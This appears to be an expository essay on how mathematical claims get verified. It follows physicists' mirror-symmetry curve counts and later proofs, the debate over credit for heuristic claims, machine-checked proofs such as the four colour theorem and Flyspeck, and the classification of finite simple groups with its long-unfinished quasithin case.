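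The next coefficient is 4,876,875. Subtracting 2,875 and dividing by 8 gives 609,250, the number of conics. The one after that is 8,564,575,000, and the same procedure with 27 in place of 8 gives 317,206,375 curves of degree three. The calculation can be continued to any degree.

Much of the reasoning was not mathematics in the usual sense. In *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, Morrison rewrote it for mathematicians and separated the four physicists' calculations from their assumptions. They had computed a series on the mirror and assumed that it matched the one on the quintic. They had only a rough derivation of the rule for repeated wrapping.

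Their main evidence was that the divisions gave whole numbers. After the subtraction, the third coefficient had to be a multiple of 27, the fourth a multiple of 64, and so on. They had computed at least ten coefficients. If these had been arbitrary whole numbers, the chance of all ten divisions giving whole numbers would have been about one in 5 × 10¹⁹. Morrison added that it was just as remarkable that the coefficients were whole numbers at all, and he knew of no proof that they had to be.

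### The clash over degree three

The Norwegian geometers Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had meanwhile written a computer program to count the degree-three curves by established methods. Its result was 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure.

Physicists and mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 1991 to discuss the predictions. The link between the two kinds of space looked absurd to most geometers, and Morrison later called it "totally outrageous" in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Explore Mirror Link Between Two Geometric Worlds* (2018). That summer Ellingsrud and Strømme found a mistake in the program behind the geometers' number, and the corrected program gave 317,206,375, as the physicists had predicted. Until then it had been natural to blame the physicists for the disagreement, because the geometers' number rested on theorems. Morrison's guide, dated July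 1991, has the sentence "Unfortunately, there seem to be difficulties with n₃", followed by "Not any more!!"

The two sides resolved the disagreement within months because each had given a specific number. Enriques and Severi had no such test for their long dispute. The disagreement also exposed an error that might have gone unnoticed for years, since nobody else had a count of degree-three curves to compare with the Norwegian one.

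By January 1993, geometers had verified three of the predicted numbers for the quintic, according to *Rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds* (Katz, 1993). *Mirror Symmetry for Two Parameter Models* (1993) compared a prediction for a different threefold with another count by Ellingsrud and Strømme, and the two agreed. In 1994 Maxim Kontsevich confirmed the fourth number for the quintic, 242,467,530,000.

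### What the proofs established

To prove the predictions in every degree, mathematicians first had to decide what to count. Over the following years they settled on Gromov–Witten invariants, which count maps from curves into a space rather than the curves themselves. A map can wrap around a curve more than once, and in infinitely many ways, because the points where it folds back can lie anywhere. Clader stresses that the invariants are therefore often not literal counts and need not be whole numbers. For the quintic in degree two, the invariant is 609,609.375, because each of the 609,250 conics contributes one and the double wrappings of each of the 2,875 lines contribute an eighth.

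Kontsevich gave the definition that made these invariants computable and found a way to evaluate them. The projective space around the quintic has symmetries that rescale each coordinate separately, and his method uses them to reduce the calculation to a sum over the maps they leave in place. These maps correspond to diagrams of points and lines, so the sum is finite. But the number of terms grows quickly with the degree, so the method confirmed individual numbers without explaining the whole list.

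In 1996, Alexander Givental found relations that determine all of these sums at once and showed that the mirror series satisfies the same relations. Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published a second proof in 1997. *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024) credits Givental with proving the physicists' original statement. Some mathematicians thought Givental's paper was incomplete, and credit was disputed for years. In *Mirror Symmetry and Algebraic Geometry* (1999), Cox and Katz worked through both approaches and concluded that each proves every prediction for the quintic. The first proof came five years after the physicists' prediction, and the second came a year later.

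The theorem does not quite match the 1991 claim, which was about curves. Cox and Katz point out that the difference appears in degree ten. A general quintic contains 17,601,000 plane curves of degree five that cross themselves six times. At each crossing, one can join two copies of the curve so that a map passes from one copy to the other, which gives six objects of degree ten for each plane curve. The predicted number, 704,288,164,978,454,686,113,488,249,750, therefore includes 6 × 17,601,000 = 105,606,000 objects that are not curves of degree ten. The physicists had tested their arithmetic by checking that division by 10³ gave a whole number. It still does with these objects included, so the test could not detect them. Clemens's conjecture says that the number of true curves in each degree is finite, and Trygve Johnsen and Steven Kleiman had proved it up to degree nine by 1996.

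Rational curves, which have no holes, are the simplest case. Physicists extended the predictions to curves with one hole (genus one) in 1993, and Aleksey Zinger published a proof sixteen years later, in 2009. Predictions for the quintic now reach genus 64, according to a University of Illinois (2024) article, and proofs remain well behind.

### Four other predictions

Edward Witten made a conjecture about two-dimensional gravity in 1990, and Kontsevich proved it two years later. Physicists had two models of this gravity. One adds up random surfaces made of small triangles, and the other uses intersection numbers, which describe the space of all possible shapes of a surface as a whole. Witten reasoned that both models describe the same physics, so the intersection numbers should obey the equations physicists had already found for the triangulated surfaces. Kontsevich's proof cuts surfaces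 into pieces that can be labeled with diagrams and summed.

In 1992 John Cardy derived a formula for percolation, a model of how liquid seeps through a porous material. He used conformal field theory, which assumes that the pattern looks statistically the same after any distortion that preserves angles. In one version of the model, a coin toss decides whether each cell of a fine honeycomb is black or white. Cardy's formula gives the probability that a black path connects two parts of a region's boundary. The formula is complicated, but Lennart Carleson noticed that it becomes simple for an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The probability that a black path joins one side to a stretch of length x on a neighbouring side, measured from the corner opposite the first side, is x. Robert Langlands and colleagues had simulated crossings on several lattices, and their results matched Cardy's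 formula. In 2001 Stanislav Smirnov proved both the formula and the underlying assumption for the honeycomb. His proof depends on a special feature of that lattice and does not carry over to a square grid, although simulations give the same probabilities there.

Giorgio Parisi's formula of 1979 solved a model of disordered magnets. The model can be described as a teacher dividing N pupils into two classes. Every pair has a random score, drawn from a bell curve, which the teacher adds to a total if the two share a class and subtracts if they do not. For large N the best possible total is about 0.763 × N^(3/2). Physicists used the replica trick, in which they imagine *n* copies of the system, do the calculation for whole numbers *n*, and then set *n* to zero. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick assumed that all copies behave alike. They noted that their answer, which corresponds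 to 0.798, led to a negative entropy at low temperature. This is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of a number of arrangements. Parisi removed the problem by letting the copies differ in an endless hierarchy. Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that the true value cannot exceed Parisi's, and Michel Talagrand's proof that the two are equal appeared in 2006.

The DOZZ formula comes from Liouville theory, a model of random curved surfaces. Harald Dorn and Hans-Jörg Otto found it in 1994, and the brothers Alexander and Alexei Zamolodchikov found it independently in 1995. Both pairs knew the answer for certain special values of the parameters and looked for a natural function that agreed with it there. The Zamolodchikovs said that their argument motivated a guess and was not a derivation, then tested the guess numerically against a consistency condition that any such theory must satisfy.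 Antti Kupiainen, Rémi Rhodes and Vincent Vargas posted a proof in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2020. They could not have begun much earlier, because nobody had a rigorous definition of the theory until they and François David gave one in 2014.

The table also includes three claims that failed or were still waiting for a proof, which a list of celebrated theorems would leave out.

| Prediction | Claimed | What became of it | Lag in years |
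|---|---|---|---|
| Witten, intersection numbers | 1990 | Kontsevich proved it in 1992 | 2 |
| Candelas and colleagues, curves on the quintic | 1991 | Givental proved it in 1996, and Lian, Liu and Yau in 1997 | 5 |
| Cardy, percolation | 1992 | Smirnov proved it in 2001 for the honeycomb | 9 |
| Dorn and Otto, Liouville theory | 1994 | Kupiainen, Rhodes and Vargas proved it in 2017 | 23 |
| Parisi, disordered magnets | 1979 | Talagrand completed the proof in 2006 | 27 |
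| Alexander and Orbach, random walks on percolation clusters | 1982 | Simulations contradicted it in two dimensions in 1984 | none |
| Every Calabi–Yau threefold has a mirror | about 1990 | False as stated | none |
| Strominger, Yau and Zaslow, cause of mirror symmetry | 1996 | Unproved in general in 2018 | at least 22 |

The median lag among the five proved predictions is nine years. The two longest lags had different causes. Liouville theory lacked a precise definition, and the proof came three years after it had one. Parisi's model was precisely defined from the start, but the replica trick had no steps that mathematicians could make rigorous, so Guerra and Talagrand had to find another method.

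### Failures and what stood in for proof

Shlomo Alexander and Raymond Orbach studied a random walker on a percolation cluster at the point where the cluster just becomes infinite. They proposed that the spectral dimension, which describes how often the walker returns to its start, is 4/3 in every dimension. This value fitted the data of the time, but more precise simulations in 1984 gave roughly 1.32 in two dimensions. The conjecture's error there was too small for a rough numerical check to detect. In 2009 Gady Kozma and Asaf Nachmias proved that 4/3 is right when the dimension is high enough.

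The first general statement of mirror symmetry failed for a simpler reason. Some Calabi–Yau threefolds are rigid, meaning that their shape cannot vary. The mirror of a rigid threefold would be unable to vary in size, which is impossible for a Calabi–Yau threefold. Morrison gave this counterexample in the guide and offered a weaker version that begins "To most pairs". Andrew Strominger, Yau and Eric Zaslow later proposed that the symmetry arises because one can break a threefold into doughnut-shaped pieces, replace each radius by its reciprocal, and reassemble the pieces as the mirror. The difficulty is with pieces that have shrunk to radius zero. Quanta Magazine reported in 2018 that mathematicians knew some 400 million mirror pairs but had no general proof of why they exist.

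While they waited for proofs, physicists judged their predictions by three kinds of evidence. Simulations supported Cardy's formula and refuted Alexander and Orbach's. Agreement between independent methods supported Witten's conjecture and the curve counts. This is stronger evidence than simulation, because a wrong calculation is unlikely to match a correct one in nine digits. The third was internal consistency, such as whether curve counts were whole numbers or entropy was positive. This ruled out Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's answer but could not show what the degree-ten number counted.

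### Who gets the credit for proving it?

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn warned that physicists' unproved guesses would harm mathematics. They compared the subject with physics, where some people theorise and others do experiments. They argued that proof plays the part of experiment in mathematics, because it makes claims reliable and often turns up something new. String theorists could not test their ideas in a laboratory, so mathematicians had become their experimenters without agreeing on the rules.

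They worried mainly about incentives. Mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result. If a famous person announces a theorem with a sketchy argument and takes full credit, someone who then spends years on the proof is credited only with filling in details, whereas the same work on an open conjecture would make a career. "Rigorous mathematicians tend to flee the shadow of a big claim", they wrote, and work in the field can stop. They also argued that a small share of unreliable papers would force everyone to spend far more time checking, and that students would copy the style of leading theorists without having their training.

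One of their examples involved Jaffe himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a proof that phase transitions, like the freezing of water, occur in a certain quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so James Glimm, Jaffe and Thomas Spencer resumed their own work on the problem and found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

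Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label speculation by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and putting a warning in the title. They wanted journals to stop publishing announcements unless a full paper had passed review, and they wanted whoever supplied the proof to get a major share of the credit.

Richard Palais, the editor, invited replies to Jaffe and Quinn's article before it appeared. He explained in *Editor's column* (1994) that he had invited people the article named, some of them critically, and others with known opinions, so the replies were not a poll of mathematicians. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn reported that most of the reaction they had received from mathematicians was favourable.

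Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), agreed that authors should separate proof from heuristics but found the article "too authoritarian". He argued that young subjects need bold and doubtful arguments, like Euler's, and that rigorous proofs of physicists' results by other methods were already making the original reasoning more credible. He also rejected the article's rule about credit, giving the example of William Hodge, whose proof of a central theorem in geometry was faulty. Better analysts repaired it, but mathematicians still honour Hodge for the idea. One item on Atiyah's list of proved results, information about rational curves on Calabi–Yau threefolds, was premature, because geometers had then confirmed only a few of the numbers for the quintic.

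Mandelbrot said the proposed rules would create a police state, and cited percolation, where physicists had found many properties while mathematicians lagged far behind. Schwarz objected that the word "conjecture" covers everything from wild guesses to near certainties, among which he counted the mirror numbers. The historian Gray doubted that labels would help with honest mistakes, because an author and referee who both believe a proof will call the result a theorem. Mac Lane disagreed with Atiyah and held that a result is not mathematics until somebody proves it. William Thurston, whom the article had criticised, answered in a separate essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994).

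The five proved predictions are evidence against the fear that physicists' claims would discourage mathematicians from proving them. Kontsevich won a Fields Medal in 1998 partly for proving Witten's conjecture, and Smirnov won one in 2010 for his work on percolation. Mandelbrot had written in 1994 that anyone who solved percolation rigorously would deserve mathematicians' acclaim. Talagrand received the Abel Prize in 2024. Physicists received credit too, and Parisi won a Nobel Prize in 2021 for his work on disordered systems. But these problems are famous, and a table of them cannot show how many smaller predictions nobody tried to prove.

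Mathematicians probably took up the proofs because everyone knew that the claims were unproved. Jaffe and Quinn noted that mathematicians treat papers in physics journals as speculative, so publishing there already labels a claim as speculative. Most of the damage they described came from mathematicians who announced theorems, such as Severi and later Dobrushin and Minlos. Jaffe and Quinn therefore seem to have been right about the value of labels, but wrong to think that physicists posed the main danger. Schwarz's objection also holds up, since Alexander and Orbach's number and the mirror numbers would have carried the same label in 1994, and one of these predictions was wrong. Gray was right that labels have limits, because Ellingsrud and Strømme believed their first count, and the error came to light only through a competing number.

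In August 2025 Kontsevich and three co-authors posted a proof, built on ideas from string theory, that almost no cubic fourfold can be parametrised by four free variables. Morin had claimed in 1940 that all of them can. The new paper presents its result as a theorem, so readers don't get the warning a physics journal would have given that the argument may not be rigorous. In December, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that specialists did not yet understand the proof. Some trusted it because of Kontsevich's reputation, and others hesitated because he is known for bold claims. Reading groups in several countries were working through it, and the magazine expected the review to take years.

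## What happened when computers did part of the proof?

The program that miscounted curves on the quintic in 1991 did a calculation that a geometer could in principle have done by hand. By then, mathematicians had also used computers for proof steps that no person could complete. The first famous case was the four colour theorem, where checking proofs had already been a problem.

### A wrong proof that stood for eleven years

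In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Counties that touch only at a corner may share a colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for every map.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for any map with fewer. We can assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner, because shifting the borders slightly makes this true and never makes a map easier to colour. Euler's formula then implies that the numbers of sides of all F countries add up to 6F − 12. The average is below six, so some country has at most five neighbours.

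Now shrink this country to a point, colour the remaining map with four colours, and expand the country again. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Suppose the country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbour and mark every red or blue country connected to it through red and blue countries alone. If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swap red and blue along it. The red neighbour turns blue, and red becomes free. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so no chain of green and yellow countries can join them. Swapping green and yellow in the green neighbour's chain then turns that neighbour yellow and frees green.

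A country with five neighbours sometimes needs two such swaps. Each works on its own, but the first can break the chain that made the second safe. Nobody noticed this until Percy Heawood pointed it out in 1890. Peter Guthrie Tait's different proof of 1880 also lasted 11 years, until Julius Petersen found a gap in it in 1891. Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* finds some value in both failures, since Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough.

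### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's plan was still useful despite his mistake. He had shown that every map of the relevant kind contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Mathematicians call such a list of patterns, at least one of which must appear, an unavoidable set. Kempe then tried to show that each pattern is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. His argument works for every pattern except the country with five neighbours, so later mathematicians replaced that one with larger clusters of countries, called configurations.

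In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries, surrounded by a ring of six others, is reducible. The test for reducibility goes through every way of colouring the ring with four colours. Each colouring must either extend to the countries inside or turn into one that does after swaps like Kempe's in the map outside. If every colouring passes, one can remove the diamond, colour the smaller map that is left, make any swaps needed, and put the diamond back with colours that fit. The test is mechanical, but the work grows quickly with the size of the ring, and a ring of fourteen countries has almost 200,000 colourings.

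Proving that a list is unavoidable takes another method, discharging, which Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. In one version, each country with *k* sides starts with a charge of 10 × (6 − *k*), so a five-sided country has 10, a six-sided one has 0 and a seven-sided one has −10. Euler's formula makes the total 120 on every map. On a football, for example, the twelve pentagons have 10 each and the hexagons have 0. Charge then moves between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules, which keep the total at 120, so at least one country ends up with a positive charge. The last step is to check that all the surroundings that could leave a country with a positive charge contain a configuration from the list.

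### Appel and Haken

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem in 1976. Their list had 1,936 configurations, according to *Passages of Proof* by Calude, Calude and Marcus, and they later cut it to 1,476. A computer took about 1,200 hours to test whether the configurations were reducible. Appel and Haken did the discharging by hand, with 487 rules and some 10,000 cases. According to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped with the hand checking.

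Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes two objections mathematicians raised to the earlier computer-assisted proof. Many had expected such a simple statement to have a proof that explained it, and were disappointed to get assembly code for an IBM 370. Others doubted that anyone could be sure the programs were correct, or that they computed what the theorem required. The mathematician Ron Graham asked whether an argument that no human can hope to check is really a proof.

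The part done by hand was also hard to check. In 1986 Appel and Haken wrote that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. They added that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail. The most thorough attempt that Thomas knew of was by a student named Schmidt, who checked about 40% of the first part in the year allowed for a master's thesis.

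Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour also tried to check the proof, soon gave up, and worked out their own, which they published in 1997. The new proof still needs a computer, but it has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They gave the discharging to the computer too, and wrote that part out in about 13,000 lines that a person can read one at a time. Thomas conceded that reading them all would take "persistence and determination my coauthors and I do not possess". Other people checked the computer work by writing their own programs. Two of Thomas's students each confirmed one half, and Gašper Fijavž, a student of Bojan Mohar, confirmed both. The theorem now had two proofs with different lists, so a mistake in one list would no longer have threatened it.

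Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. The project began as a test of whether Coq was fast enough to run the reducibility computation. The proof covers the programs as well as the mathematics, because the programs run inside Coq and Gonthier proved that they do what the argument requires. A sceptic has to read only about 230 of its roughly 60,000 lines, which define the real numbers and maps and state the theorem. The sceptic also has to trust Coq, the compiler and the processor, but people use all three for many other jobs, which would probably expose a serious fault.

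Whether the formal statement matches the four colour theorem depends on those 230 lines. For example, four colours are not always enough if a country can consist of two separate pieces, so the definition has to exclude such countries.

### Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Around 1990 the Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang announced a proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to it in 1994. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the research area became "toxic" for a few years.

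Hales and his former graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, with about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Because a packing contains infinitely many balls, the first step cuts space into pieces around the balls and shows that any packing denser than Kepler's must contain an unusually crowded cluster of one ball and its close neighbours. The second step records each possible cluster as a graph, a diagram with a dot for each neighbouring ball and lines between some of the dots. A program listed the roughly 5,000 graphs that a counterexample could have. The third step rules these out one at a time. Each graph limits the distances between the balls, and another program shows that no real arrangement can satisfy all of those limits.

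The argument also needs about a thousand inequalities, each with up to six variables, because a tetrahedron has six edges. Testing an inequality at millions of points doesn't prove that it holds between them, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x between 1 and 2, we can start with the fact that arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11 in that range. The difference then lies between 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 and 2 − 0.78 = 1.22, which doesn't settle the question, but cutting the range in half does. Between 1 and 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.99, so the difference is at least 0.01. Between 1.5 and 2, the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. The inequalities in the proof needed far more cuts and a more precise way of bounding each piece.

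The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, where most journals use one to three. The referees ran seminars on the proof for whole academic years. They ran consistency checks and reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, without trying to read all the code. In 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal planned to print a warning that parts of the proof had been impossible to check, but according to MathWorld, the 2005 paper contains no such warning. The full proof came out in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

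### Flyspeck

In January 2003, while the paper was still pending, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof. He named it Flyspeck, which contains the initials of "formal proof of Kepler", and guessed that it would take 20 person-years. On 10 August 2014, the Flyspeck team announced that it had finished. Hales later estimated that the project had taken about 20 work years and that the proof ran to about half a million lines of code.

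Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi shared the work. Once they had agreed on the definitions and the statements of the lemmas, anyone anywhere could prove a lemma, and the proof assistant checked the proof. Most of the work used HOL Light, whose kernel has a few hundred lines of code, ten rules of inference and three axioms. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces, and checking these took about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on 32 processors. A second team repeated the calculation at Radboud University and got identical results.

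Flyspeck checked a revised proof, not the one from 1998. Hales found that rewriting the mathematics nearly always advanced the project more than formalising it as it stood. With every detail spelled out, the text at one point reached almost 600 pages. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal published a better way of cutting up space, and Hales adopted it. Because the proof had changed, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, do not claim that the original was free of errors. The referees had been right about the theorem but had missed a good deal in the argument. Hales and his colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one, in the text's main estimate. They also found a bug in the original program that listed the graphs. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused two graphs to go missing from an early draft of the new proof.

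The formal statement takes only a few lines. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number *c* such that a spherical container of radius *r* holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. For *r* = 1,000, the first term is about 740 million. The second term accounts for the container's edge and shrinks relative to the first as *r* grows.

The match between statements is less secure inside the proof. The Munich group checked the list of graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and the HOL Light proof assumes a hand-translated version of the result. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link". The two systems also used different definitions of a planar graph, so the team had to prove that the definitions fit together.

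### A proof of 200 terabytes

Gonthier and the Flyspeck team started from arguments written for human readers. In 2016 a program produced a proof that was already in a form a computer could check.

The boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. Ron Graham had offered a $100 prize for it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. The possible case is easy to check, because a computer can test a colouring in a second. To check the impossible case, a checker would have to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

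In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 7,825² equals both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800², so 7,825 can have neither colour, and valid colourings stop at 7,824. The hard part is proving that the four smaller numbers must be coloured this way.

Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a list of constraints, two for each triple. One rules out all three numbers being red, and the other rules out all three being blue. They split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of some numbers, and a solver showed that no case could satisfy all the constraints. This took 800 processors about two days, or 35,000 processor-hours. The solver's proof was almost 200 terabytes, and they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it.

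A file like this is a certificate, a record of an argument in steps so small that a simple program can check them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) gives a tiny example with five constraints, which you can read as a host's rules for a dinner.

1. Ann or Bob comes.
2. If Ann comes, so does Bob.
3. If Bob comes, so does Ann.
4. If Ann comes, so does Carol.
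5. Bob and Carol do not both come.

No guest list obeys all five rules. A certificate proving this adds four lines to the rules, and each new line gives the numbers of the lines needed to check it.

6. Ann comes (1, 3).
7. Bob comes (6, 2).
8. Carol comes (6, 4).
9. Contradiction (7, 8, 5).

To verify line 6, the checker assumes that Ann stays away. Line 1 then forces Bob to come, and line 3 forces Ann to come, which contradicts the assumption. The checker verifies the other lines the same way. It only has to follow steps that the solver had to search for. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues print a complete checker in 25 lines of Python.

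They also wrote a checker in Coq and proved that if it accepts a certificate, the constraints are contradictory. This holds even if the certificate contains mistakes, since a wrong hint can only make the checker reject it. So nobody has to trust the solver. They ran the Coq checker on all one million cases, using a more detailed certificate of 389 terabytes. The run took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as the solver needed to regenerate the proof. A separate check that the million cases cover every possibility took twelve minutes.

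The constraints still have to express Graham's question, which is the statement-match problem again. That problem is small here because the program that writes the constraints has only 19 lines.

### Checking caught up when machines did it

| Result | Announced | Checking by people | Machine check | Lag to the machine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | One student checked 40% of the first part | Gonthier, 2005 | 29 years |
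| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Twelve referees stopped at 99% certainty | Flyspeck, 2014 | 16 years |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | May 2016 | Impossible | Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, October 2016 | 5 months |

People did not finish checking any of the three proofs without a machine. The four colour theorem comes closest to an exception, because the 1997 proof had settled most doubts eight years before Gonthier's. But the 1997 proof convinced people partly because several of them had written separate programs that gave matching results.

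The table makes progress look faster than it was. The triples problem needed hardly any theory, so almost its whole proof was already in a form that a checker could use. The other two proofs included long written arguments that people had to turn into code. For the Kepler conjecture, this took more labour than finding the proof. Hales worked on the proof full-time from January 1994 and Ferguson joined later, so together they spent fewer than ten person-years on it before the announcement, while Flyspeck took about 20. Formalisation now takes far less labour, but in 2014 a team could justify that much work only for a very famous theorem.

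The machine checks settled whether the theorems were true but left some complaints unanswered. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and using it.

### Conjectures from computation

Mathematicians also used computers to find new facts and new things to prove. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, a counterexample, checkable by hand, to a conjecture Euler made in 1769.

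A few years earlier, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had used a computer in Cambridge to study equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another exact solution. Repeating the construction gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. Some equations of this type need two or more starting solutions to produce the rest, while others have only finitely many solutions in fractions. The number of starting solutions needed is the equation's rank, and nobody had a method guaranteed to find it.

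Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer counted solutions using remainders after division by a prime, as Weil had done. For example, the equation y² = x³ − 2 has six solutions in remainders after division by 5, including the point at infinity. They divided the count for each prime by the prime, which gives 6/5 here, and multiplied these ratios for all primes up to a limit X. As X increased, the product stayed roughly level for equations of rank 0. It seemed to grow like the logarithm of X for rank 1 and like the square of the logarithm for rank 2.

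Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer published a precise version of this pattern as a conjecture in 1965. By 1990 Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin had proved an important part of it, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a full proof. Like Weil's conjectures, the conjecture added nothing to the backlog. Anyone with a computer could repeat the counts or try new equations.

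## What happened to proofs too long for any one person to check?

A computer wrote a 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples that is too long for anyone to read. Probably nobody has read all of the earlier proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, though people wrote it by hand. About a hundred mathematicians worked on it, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s.

### The list of simple groups

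A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives another member, and every transformation has a reverse. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, uses a cube as an example. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations.

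Many groups break down into smaller ones. A cube has three axes through the centres of opposite faces, and each of its 24 rotations rearranges these axes in one of six ways. Four of the rotations, the half-turn about each axis and the rotation that does nothing, leave all three axes in place. The group of 24 therefore splits into a group of six and a group of four, and both of these split further. The group of 60 rotations of a dodecahedron does not split, and mathematicians call such a group simple. Every finite group is built from simple groups, much as every whole number is a product of primes, although the same simple groups can fit together in more than one way.

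The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. The easiest are the rotations of a wheel with a prime number of spokes. A second family consists of the rearrangements of five or more cards that take an even number of swaps. With five cards, this is the dodecahedron's group again. Sixteen more families consist of matrices over finite number systems like those in Weil's conjectures. The remaining 26 groups, called sporadic groups, belong to no family.

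Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s. Nobody found another until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965, and mathematicians found the other twenty within about a decade. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Robert Griess constructed it in 1980 from an algebra with 196,884 dimensions. The hard part was proving that there were no more.

### Sharing out the work

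The proof begins with the smallest simple group missing from the list, assuming there is one. Every group inside it is smaller and so consists of known pieces (Testa, 2026). The task is to show that the whole group must be a known one too.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that the missing group must have an even number of elements. It therefore contains an involution, a transformation that undoes itself, such as a half-turn. Richard Brauer had proposed in 1954 to study an involution through its centraliser, the set of transformations that give the same result whether done before or after it. In the dodecahedron's group, the centraliser of a half-turn has just four members. Brauer and Kenneth Fowler showed that only finitely many simple groups can share a given centraliser, so knowing this small part of a group greatly narrows the possibilities for the whole.

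The problem then becomes a long list of cases, one for each kind of centraliser, which different people can work on separately. Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recounts in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

Axiom Math puts the proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A 2015 *Scientific American* article notes that some people say 10,000, and 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, gives nearly 20,000. The estimates probably differ because nobody had settled which papers belonged to the proof. Reading 15,000 pages at ten pages per working day would take about six years.

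Referees checked the articles in the classification of finite simple groups one at a time, but no journal was responsible for checking that they fitted together. *Big mathematics*, by the historian Volker Remmert and the group theorist Rebecca Waldecker, treats the classification as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. The consensus in 1983 that the proof was finished was wrong.

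### The missing case

Quasithin groups are, roughly, those that resemble small groups of matrices over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had taken on this case and written about 800 pages, but never finished or published them. Gorenstein believed the case was done when he made the announcement. In 1985, the summary below the headline of Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* described the proof as 15,000 pages long without indicating that this case was still open.

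The number theorist Jean-Pierre Serre later recalled asking specialists about the gap. They told him it wasn't a gap, only something nobody had written up. Enriques had talked similarly about unfinished proofs, and here too the optimists were right that the theorem was true. But finishing the case took Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith 1,221 pages, which they published in 2004, twenty-one years after Gorenstein's announcement. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon added another, much smaller case that earlier work had left out because of a miscalculation about one of the Mathieu groups.

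Mathematicians relied on the classification throughout this period, and many said so in their papers. Readers could therefore see which results would be in doubt if the classification failed, as they could with results that assumed Weil's conjectures.

### A proof that depended on its experts

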